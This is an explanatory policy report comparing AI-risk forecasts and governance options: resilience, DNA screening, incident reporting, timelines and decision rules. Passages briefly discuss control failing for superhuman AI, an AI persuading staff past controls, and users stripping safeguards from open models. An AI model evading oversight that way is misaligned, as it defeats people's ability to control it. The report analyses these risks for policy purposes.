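They think the first three would help however AI develops. They recommend the fourth more cautiously, because open models and competition could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

The fourth part follows from their opposition to nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. Such policies include licensing developers and banning open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. If safety depends on keeping a model secret, a single theft can remove that protection. One flaw in a model used by thousands of programs exposes them all, much as worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. Enforcement would also have to become more intrusive as training got cheaper.

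They contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium, and claim that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. This is true of copying a finished model, which takes almost no resources, but not of training a frontier model, which takes huge numbers of chips from a few suppliers. Chip controls could therefore limit who trains the next frontier model without stopping existing ones from spreading.

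### What the two sides agreed on

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists 11 points on which the two sides agree. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Both sides think AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that strong AGI within ten years would not be normal at all. They think it probably won't arrive before 2029, and none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of that year.

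Both sides agree that nobody has solved alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They oppose letting AI control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They want developers to disclose their safety measures and let independent auditors test their models. They also want governments to protect whistleblowers and outside researchers, hire technical experts, and watch for rapid progress that a company is keeping secret.

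The statement, published in the magazine Asterisk, also supports using AI to defend against cyberattacks. It doesn't mention DNA screening or emergency plans. Narayanan and Kapoor's own programme includes DNA screening, and emergency plans follow from the programme's early-warning systems.

The two sides still disagree about what happens once AI matches the best humans. The three AI 2027 forecasters gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI and expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think that building strong AGI will require long real-world experience, which a laboratory can't speed up at will. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

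The two sides also disagree about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor think that limits on what AI systems may do can contain the danger even if alignment fails. AI 2027 agrees for weaker systems, but expects such controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman.

### Patching and defending software

Making software safer requires finding a flaw, writing a fix and getting users to install it. AI can speed up the first two steps. Programs called fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks, have long found flaws on a scale no person can match. Anyone can download fuzzers, but they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders know their own systems better than attackers do. Google has added language models to the fuzzers it uses on open-source software, and OpenAI's agents found flaws in the company's own systems during the September pause.

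Security depends partly on whether defenders or attackers get a new tool first. Suppose a model can find 100 serious flaws in a program. If the program's maker uses the model first and fixes all 100, an attacker with the same model won't find them in the updated program. But the fixes also show attackers where the flaws were, so a school that runs the program and hasn't installed the fixes may be in more danger than before.

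Narayanan and Kapoor write in their May essay that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended. They say OpenAI's cybersecurity grants and Project Glasswing, a security effort linked to Anthropic's Mythos model, are important but insufficient. They want governments to help these organisations test their systems with AI, and to pay outsiders who report flaws.

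OODA Loop's *The OODA Network April 2026 Monthly Meeting* (2026) reports that the network's members thought organisations had 12 to 36 months to rebuild their defences or face large-scale failures. This estimate is the opinion of people at one meeting. Company directors who met for Tapestry Networks' *AI, Mythos, and the cybersecurity inflection point* (2026) described AI as both a new source of risk and an indispensable defence.

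### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories can order custom DNA from companies. A company that screens orders compares each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. If something looks wrong, a person investigates before the order ships. Screening works against a would-be attacker whether the instructions came from an AI model, a website or a textbook.

Most alarms will be false because so few orders are dangerous. Suppose companies receive a million orders, ten of them dangerous, and screening catches nine of the ten but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Staff then have to investigate about 10,000 alarms, of which nine are real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the total to about 1,000. Better screening therefore has to reduce false alarms as well as catch more threats. It also has to cover most suppliers, because an attacker can look for one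 that doesn't check.

Nobody can measure how many attacks screening prevents, because such attacks are extremely rare. The argument for screening is that an attacker with good instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill to make a weapon. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest asking trusted experts to try to beat the defences with AI's help, which would at least reveal gaps. In May 2026 they still recommended better screening, along with tracking who has access to dangerous materials.

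### Reports, outside evaluators and whistleblowers

These measures get information out of AI companies. If one company reports an incident, others can check whether their own systems have the same weakness. Reports also give researchers better data than the public AI Incident Database, which relies on news stories and so omits incidents that journalists didn't hear about or didn't consider newsworthy.

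The American state laws cover few incidents, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the European reporting duty also has important limits. LawAI wants regulators to interpret the duty in light of its purpose, so that companies have to report incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. It also points to two incidents that came to light later: a May 2026 incident involving the software distribution service RubyGems, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

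Outside evaluators can check claims that a company has an interest in making. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, published an analysis by Rabanser and colleagues, who noticed that the "single prompt" was thousands of lines long. Google hadn't checked whether the agents had copied existing code, and it hadn't released the prompt, the code or the logs, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the claim was true.

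The weaknesses that METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI are better evidence that outsiders catch problems companies miss. Independent researchers without an invitation often have to break a model's safeguards to test them, which usually violates the developer's terms of service and can lead to a ban or a lawsuit. In 2024, 350 researchers and advocates asked for a legal safe harbour for such work. Two years later, Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no concrete federal action on safe harbours, transparency or auditing, although both sides of the forecasting dispute want all three. The White House accord has since added only a voluntary promise of auditors.

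Whistleblower protection matters most when a company's account is incomplete. For example, only people inside Anthropic would know if the deletions from METR's report concealed a danger. A law like California's SB 53 makes it safer for them to report one, but it helps only if employees recognise the danger and someone in government can understand and act on what they say.

### Emergency plans

An emergency plan specifies who will shut down a compromised system, how essential services will continue without it, and where the backups are. A hospital may hesitate to disconnect its network because doing so could harm patients, but one that has practised working on paper can disconnect within minutes.

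Finance provides a precedent. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part, American markets introduced new circuit breakers. These rules halt trading when prices move too sharply, so they don't depend on predicting what will cause the next crash.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build early-warning systems for AI and send information quickly to the organisations that need it. LawAI similarly argues for "optionality", or preparing governments for a broad range of scenarios. It assumes there is a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years, and deep uncertainty about how that would happen.

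Preparation is well behind what either argument requires. In one presentation, Narayanan said that on catastrophic risk "we have work to do but we're on track", but the May 2026 essay calls governments' record on resilience underwhelming. Some members of Congress had written a letter urging better coordination on cyber risks, but nobody had yet acted on it. The essay's explanation is that resilience requires many agencies to cooperate and Congress to provide money, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies by himself.

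### What a plateau would leave behind

If frontier capability stopped rising tomorrow, models that people had already downloaded would keep spreading, and open-weight developers would keep improving theirs. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, open models are months behind the best closed ones. If the lag is four months, and the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising about 15 points a year, open models are about five points behind. At their old pace, they could close that gap in four months. They might take longer if they depend on copying new methods from the leaders, or if a funding crash caused the plateau.

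After that, refusals and monitoring by the leading companies would no longer keep those capabilities from anyone, because users can remove the safeguards from a model they run themselves. But defenders would face AI whose capabilities had stopped growing, and every flaw they fixed would stay fixed. A plateau would therefore be a good time to finish slow work such as replacing old hospital systems.

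Adoption would also continue for years, along with the harms that come from use. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can say what AI's social effects will be in three to five years, even if only existing capabilities spread. AI companions and the delusions some users develop surprised most observers, while the predicted wave of election manipulation didn't materialise.

If AI progress slows, attention to its risks might fade just when defenders could catch up. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments already spend too little on preventing pandemics. "AI has hit a wall" would be a convenient reason to cut a security budget. Standing requirements, such as annual backup tests or permanent screening rules, are less likely to disappear than projects that need new money every year.

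### When defences are too slow

When AI progresses rapidly, a restriction may not last long enough for defenders to prepare. If an open model matches a restricted one after four months and a hospital needs 18 months to replace its systems, the hospital is still exposed for 14 months. Narayanan and Kapoor use this kind of gap to argue that resilience is more urgent than restriction. They accept that short restrictions can help defenders prepare, but not that governments should rely on them. The example also supports doing both, because the four-month delay helps everyone who can install a fix within that time.

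They don't promise a smooth transition. When worms first spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and defenders took time to catch up. They are optimistic because society has already coped with superhuman tools for finding software flaws, such as fuzzers. But that precedent covers only part of the problem, because a fuzzer only finds places where a program breaks, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face also worked together to break in.

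The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of their economic argument but thinks AI's risks are unlike those of earlier technologies, because AI gains abilities that even its developers didn't expect. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) also rejects their premise, yet suggests that their policy conclusions may be right. If AI is exceptional, it is even more important that defenders keep up with attackers.

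The hardest case is an AI system that can outthink the people and machines defending against it. If it can find flaws faster than anyone can fix them, or persuade staff to let it past the controls, adding more of the same defences may not help. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, in the equipment, money and permission it needs to act, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. That answer is reasonable as long as people can still refuse the system those things, but AI 2027 warns of a system powerful enough that they can't.

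Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that they could be wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says their framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. They want policymakers to be ready to change course, and they plan to turn their leaderboard for AI agents into a warning system that detects when agents can do work with large real-world effects. The system would have to give early warning, because most of the defences policymakers would then need take years to build.

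## Choosing policy when forecasters disagree

Both sides that signed the joint statement can support better hospital defences, but many other decisions depend on which side is right. A ban on larger training runs, for example, could prevent a disaster in one future and be a serious mistake in another. Decision theorists have developed several rules for choosing without knowing which future will happen, but those rules can lead to different policies given the same facts.

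### How far apart the forecasts are

Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for 2030 that they developed with the OECD. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes them in full.

| Scenario | The best AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster around 1960 |
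| Progress slows | Does well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Does many professional computer tasks that take people a month | Five decades of steadily faster chips |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or beats people at cognitive work | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Hobbs and colleagues did not assign probabilities to the four scenarios. They interviewed nine experts, who had little confidence in their own predictions, and concluded that the evidence can't rule out any of the scenarios. Their information stops in October 2025, and models have improved a lot since, so a plateau that began today would start at a higher level of capability than the one they considered.

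Scenarios like these are useful for testing a plan, because a minister can ask how a policy would turn out in each one. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), provides one set for this purpose, and *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes five more scenarios, including plateaus. But without probabilities, nobody can say how much money to spend preparing for each scenario.

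Other forecasters do give dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with strong records at forecasting in general. To count as artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the survey, an AI has to outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, for at most five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such AI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047.

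The chance that AI arrives before the defences are ready matters more to a government than the median date of 2050. Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly a 20% chance that it arrives by 2039, and some defences take years to build, so the median doesn't justify doing nothing until the 2040s.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel's founding paper, attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. So a government that knew which expert to trust would still face about half the uncertainty.

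The forecasters behind AI 2027, now the AI Futures Project, expect much faster change. They forecast when there will be an "automated coder", an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project's August update moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. Brendan Halstead, one of its forecasters, put the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

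Two more estimates fall between these and the expert panel's. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15%. RAND (2025) considers 2030 to 2040 a plausible period for AGI, or possibly earlier, but it requires AGI only to match people at most kinds of economically useful cognitive work.

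Part of the gap between 2028 and 2050 therefore comes from different milestones. AI could replace programmers long before it outperforms the best lawyers and accountants. Forecasters mainly disagree about how quickly the first would lead to the second. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made between 2018 and 2024, while superforecasters gave 8%.

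### Where a date like 2028 comes from

The AI Futures Project's preferred method uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means AI doesn't speed them up, so the forecasters track the amount above 1 and assume it doubles at a steady rate.

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The amount above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months per doubling, that is 21 months from August 2026. The table shows how the date changes with other inputs.

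| Uplift today | Doubling time | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | April 2030 |

The 3.5-month figure comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, after a correction for an unusually strong model. The two low uplifts come from a METR study. METR thinks its result is too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part and risk working without it.

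Even a starting uplift of 1.04 delays the result by only two years, because exponential growth soon makes up for a low start. With a starting uplift of 2, the doubling time would have to be more than five years to delay the result to 2050. Someone who doubts the early dates therefore has to argue that the trend won't continue or that an uplift of 20 isn't enough. Showing that AI is less useful today than Kokotajlo thinks doesn't help their case much.

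The group also extrapolated from AI companies' revenue and from METR's time horizons, and all three methods gave similar dates. This agreement makes Kokotajlo slightly more confident. It isn't very strong evidence, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and admit they may have unconsciously favoured inputs that fit their existing views.

They also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down, so a politician who quotes these dates to show that regulation is pointless has misread them.

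### How earlier forecasts have fared

The expert panel has already underestimated one trend. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest task that any model could complete with 80% success on METR's tests took a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had even closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. (Naam's figure of about four hours would put it above both forecasts.)

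AI 2027 made the opposite mistake. In its August review, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI had progressed at 70–90% of the speed in the scenario. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, or in early 2028 at 60%. Some of the scenario's other predictions were less accurate. China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, and a survey the forecasters had picked to measure public attention to AI showed no increase.

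Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, did better by adding time to his model's forecast to allow for mistakes he couldn't identify. The model predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone, by December 2028. He gave 2030 instead, which he now thinks looks closer to the truth.

These results cover a year or two and mostly concern software. They suggest that the panel is too cautious about benchmarks and that AI 2027 was somewhat too fast, but they provide little evidence about 2040. A government can't simply follow the forecaster with the best record, because nobody has a record on the question that matters most to it.

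### Four decision rules

A hypothetical government can restrict AI development now, prepare safeguards that take effect when models reach certain triggers, or wait. The table gives invented losses for each option, counting both harm from AI and harm from the policy itself, including lost benefits.

| | Scaling continues | Plateau | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
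| Prepare with triggers | 30 | 4 | 30 | 10 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 100 | 80 |

**Expected loss** weights each loss by its probability. If the chance that scaling continues is p, preparation has an expected loss of 30p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 26p. Restriction has a loss of 20 whether or not scaling continues, and waiting has an expected loss of 100p. Preparation is best when p is between about 5% and 62%. Waiting is best below that range, and restriction is best above it.

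Forecasters can disagree a great deal and still give probabilities within that range. The panel's rough 20% for AGI by 2039 and Halstead's 60% for an automated coder by 2030 describe different events, but either number would justify preparing in this example. The rule is only as reliable as the loss estimates, though. If the possible loss from waiting were 10,000 instead of 100, preparing would be better at any probability above 0.04%, so the argument would depend almost entirely on a guess about the size of the disaster.

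The **least-bad worst case** rule needs no probabilities. The government picks the option with the smallest worst-case loss, which here is restriction, at 20. The rule ignores all other outcomes, which can lead to strange choices. If preparation led to a loss of 21 when scaling continued and no loss after a plateau, the government would still choose restriction, accepting a loss of 20 after a plateau to reduce its loss by 1 if scaling continued.

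**Minimax regret** compares each option with the best choice the government could have made if it had known the future. If scaling continues, restriction is best, so preparation has a regret of 10 and waiting has a regret of 80. If scaling plateaus, waiting is best, so restriction has a regret of 20 and preparation has a regret of 4. Preparation has the smallest maximum regret, 10.

This rule suits politicians who expect people to judge them in hindsight, but adding an option the government would reject can change which of the other options it chooses. For example, a fourth option could be an emergency global ban, with a loss of 5 if scaling continues and 60 if it doesn't. The government would reject the ban because its largest regret is 60. But the ban lowers the best possible loss under continued scaling from 20 to 5, which raises preparation's largest regret to 25 while restriction's stays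 at 20. The government would therefore switch from preparation to restriction.

In **robust decision-making**, analysts start with a plan and look for ways it could fail. Robert Lempert and colleagues developed the method for long-term problems, such as water supply, where planners can't agree on probabilities. Analysts run the plan through many simulated futures, work out what the bad results have in common, then change the plan and test it again. They aim for a plan that does acceptably well in nearly every future, even if it is never the best.

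All these results assume that restriction works. If companies abroad carried on and restriction led to a loss of 40 under continued scaling, preparation would be the better choice even under the worst-case rule.

### What happens if the triggers fail

If preparation fails, the most likely reason is that nobody notices in time that a model has passed a trigger, or that a company ignores the trigger. If this raised preparation's loss under continued scaling from 30 to 60, its largest regret would rise to 40, and restriction would become the minimax regret choice. Preparation would have the lowest expected loss only if the chance of continued scaling were between about 9% and 29%, so the forecaster at 20% would still prepare, but the one at 60% would restrict.

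Better triggers therefore make the dispute over forecasts matter less, because both forecasters can support the same policy without settling whose prediction is right.

An analyst using robust decision-making would look for a way to fix the plan. Suppose the government also strengthens hospitals and computer networks, which costs another 3 in every future but limits the damage when triggers fail.

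| | Triggers work | Triggers fail | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare with triggers | 30 | 60 | 4 |
| Prepare and build defences | 33 | 38 | 7 |

If the government can tolerate a loss of 40, only the improved plan stays within that limit in every scenario. Minimax regret also favours it, even when the triggers fail, because its largest regret is 18, compared with 20 for restriction. If the triggers fail, the improved plan has a lower expected loss than restriction as long as the chance of continued scaling is below 42%, up from 29% without the improvement. If the triggers work, however, the improvement lowers that threshold from 62% to 50%. The plan would also exceed a loss limit of 35, so whether it passes the first test depends on where the government sets the limit.

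### The precautionary principle

Many people who want to restrict AI before anyone has proved it dangerous appeal to the precautionary principle, which comes mainly from environmental policy. Under its weak form, as in the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Hardly anyone objects to this form, which allows governments to act early but doesn't specify which measures to take or how much to spend.

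The strong form of the precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists wrote in 1998, requires people who want to carry out a possibly harmful activity to show that it is safe. Applied strictly to frontier AI, this would stop development, because nobody can currently prove that a much more capable model will be safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle can forbid every option. Stopping AI development might delay new medicines, or leave software flaws undiscovered until criminals find them. A government that must avoid any action that might cause serious harm can therefore neither restrict AI nor leave it alone. Sunstein argues that the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some of the dangers and overlook the rest.

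Some harms from AI would be irreversible or far larger than the harms people already suffer, such as deaths from diseases that AI might help to cure. That is a reason to treat the two differently. A defender could reply instead that the burden should fall on whoever introduces something new, but this reason is weaker because it breaks the tie only by treating existing harm as less important than new harm.

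Sunstein thinks this can make sense when regulators can't assign probabilities to a catastrophic outcome, provided that eliminating the worst case doesn't cost too much or create dangers of the same size. In the example, his version would be a good reason not to wait, since waiting risks a loss of 100 to save 4. It gives much weaker support for restriction over preparation, because restriction lowers the worst case only from 30 to 20 and adds 16 to the loss if AI plateaus. People who use the principle to argue for a ban have to show that preparation would also end in catastrophe.

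### Option value and slower adoption

When a decision is irreversible, waiting has value because the government can decide later with better information. Economists call this option value.

Delaying a decision is valuable only if somebody uses the time to learn something. For example, a company might want to publish the weights of a powerful model. This would bring benefits worth 10, but there is a 10% chance that criminals could use the model to cause damage worth 60. Publishing now is worth 10 − 6, or 4 on average, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if a year's delay would reduce the benefits to 8, and research during that year would show whether the danger is real, the company could wait and publish only if the model is safe. That is worth 90% of 8, or 7.2 on average. If the research would reveal nothing, waiting would be worth only 8 − 6, or 2, and the company should publish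 now.

Restrictions can be hard to reverse too. Researchers may move abroad, and an agency that runs a licensing system will have reasons to keep it. A rule that expires on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it preserves more options than a permanent one.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman applied similar reasoning to a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, a new technology makes every sector more productive but might turn out to cause a disaster. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that the technology is safe. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have adopted the technology can't switch back. Society does best by adopting it slowly at first, then faster as evidence grows that it is safe.

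They also found that a more powerful technology can justify slower adoption. If damage rises in proportion to the productivity gains, a faster-improving technology can also do more damage, so it is worth learning more about it before relying on it. Companies left to themselves adopt too quickly because other people bear part of the harm. A single tax on all uses generally doesn't fix this, since some sectors are riskier than others.

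The model supports delaying the use of AI in power grids more strongly than it supports stopping a training run, because it covers only harm from adoption, not harm during development. It also rests on the assumption that years without harm are evidence of safety. That is reasonable if the technology stays the same, but a safe year with current AI systems is weak evidence about much more capable ones.

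### Whether to wait for evidence

In 2024, California debated SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI developers to write and follow safety plans. Many of its opponents called for "evidence-based" policy instead. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, replied that waiting for direct evidence of an AI catastrophe means waiting until the catastrophe happens.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* warns that demands for more evidence can be used to delay regulation, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies did for years. It concludes that governments should begin with rules that bring evidence about AI's risks to light.

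Supporters of evidence-based policy can accept nearly all of this. In its more careful form, their programme has governments act now. Governments would encourage testing before release, make companies disclose their safety practices, track harm after release, protect independent researchers and fix known weaknesses such as poor software security. Supporters don't insist on controlled trials, since economic policy also relies on theory and models.

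People still disagree about how to treat a danger that has a plausible explanation but no recorded cases. Supporters of evidence-based policy often ask about marginal risk, meaning how much more harm people can do with AI than with older tools such as a search engine. This test works well for advice on making weapons, because trials with volunteers can measure the difference. It is much less helpful for the danger that people lose control of an AI system, because a search engine can't escape human control and so gives no useful baseline. Policymakers who require a measured difference before acting on this kind of risk have in effect decided in advance not to act.

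The loss table gives a rough idea of what evidence is worth. If scaling has a 50% chance of continuing, preparation is the best choice, with an expected loss of 17. A government that knew the outcome in advance would restrict if scaling continued and wait if it didn't, for an average loss of 10. Perfect information is therefore worth 7. The government shouldn't accept more than 7 in extra losses while it waits for that information, and real evidence would be worth less because it is imperfect. The government can usually collect evidence and prepare at the same time.

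Transformer recommends if-then commitments as a compromise, because no restriction applies until the evidence appears. But it warns that if lawmakers start only after a model crosses a dangerous threshold, the law might take another 24 months. So lawmakers have to write the rule beforehand, even if it takes effect only when the evidence appears.

### Comparing the three policy designs

If-then commitments, compute thresholds and resilience measures have different strengths, partly because they depend on different information.

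| | If-then commitments | Compute thresholds | Resilience measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost after a plateau | Mostly testing, if models stay below the trigger | Reports and audits that are still useful | Higher spending, but it also protects against other threats |
| Speed if AI accelerates | Fast if the safeguards are ready, otherwise only a pause helps | Applies at once to large runs, but changing the threshold is slow | Slow, often taking years |
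| Ease of reversal | Very easy for a company acting alone | Requires a new law or regulation | Easy to stop funding, but the money is gone |
| Dependence on measurement | High, because somebody has to detect the capability | Low for counting compute, high for keeping the threshold relevant | Low, though it is hard to know how much is enough |

The weakest objection to any of these measures is that the measure would cause losses if AI capabilities plateaued. None of them requires a government to give up AI's benefits before there is a sign of danger, which is why preparation has a loss of only 4 in the example.

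Acceleration is a much harder test. Triggers, thresholds and defences all need time, and faster progress leaves less of it, so all three could fail at once. Bengio and colleagues estimate that, at the upper end of current trends, developers could match today's capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. A government that adopted all three would be too optimistic if it assumed they would fail independently.

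If each of the three had an independent 20% chance of failing, all three would fail only 0.8% of the time. But suppose there is a 10% chance of sudden acceleration, and each fails 80% of the time if it happens and about 13% of the time if it doesn't. Each still fails 20% of the time overall, but the chance that all three fail is about 5%, more than six times as high.

A rule that is easy to reverse can be corrected if it turns out to be wrong, but it can also be dropped when it becomes inconvenient. A company can drop its own commitment in a day, as Anthropic showed. Legislatures take longer, which keeps both good and bad rules in place. A law could let regulators tighten or relax technical details quickly while leaving the basic duty in place, much as the EU's law does for its compute threshold.

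The designs also work better together because each can supply something another lacks. Officials can use a compute threshold to identify which companies to watch before training starts. Those companies' tests can then show whether a model has reached a trigger, and a pause gives hospitals and software makers time to install fixes. If the tests miss the danger, defences that don't depend on them still limit the damage.
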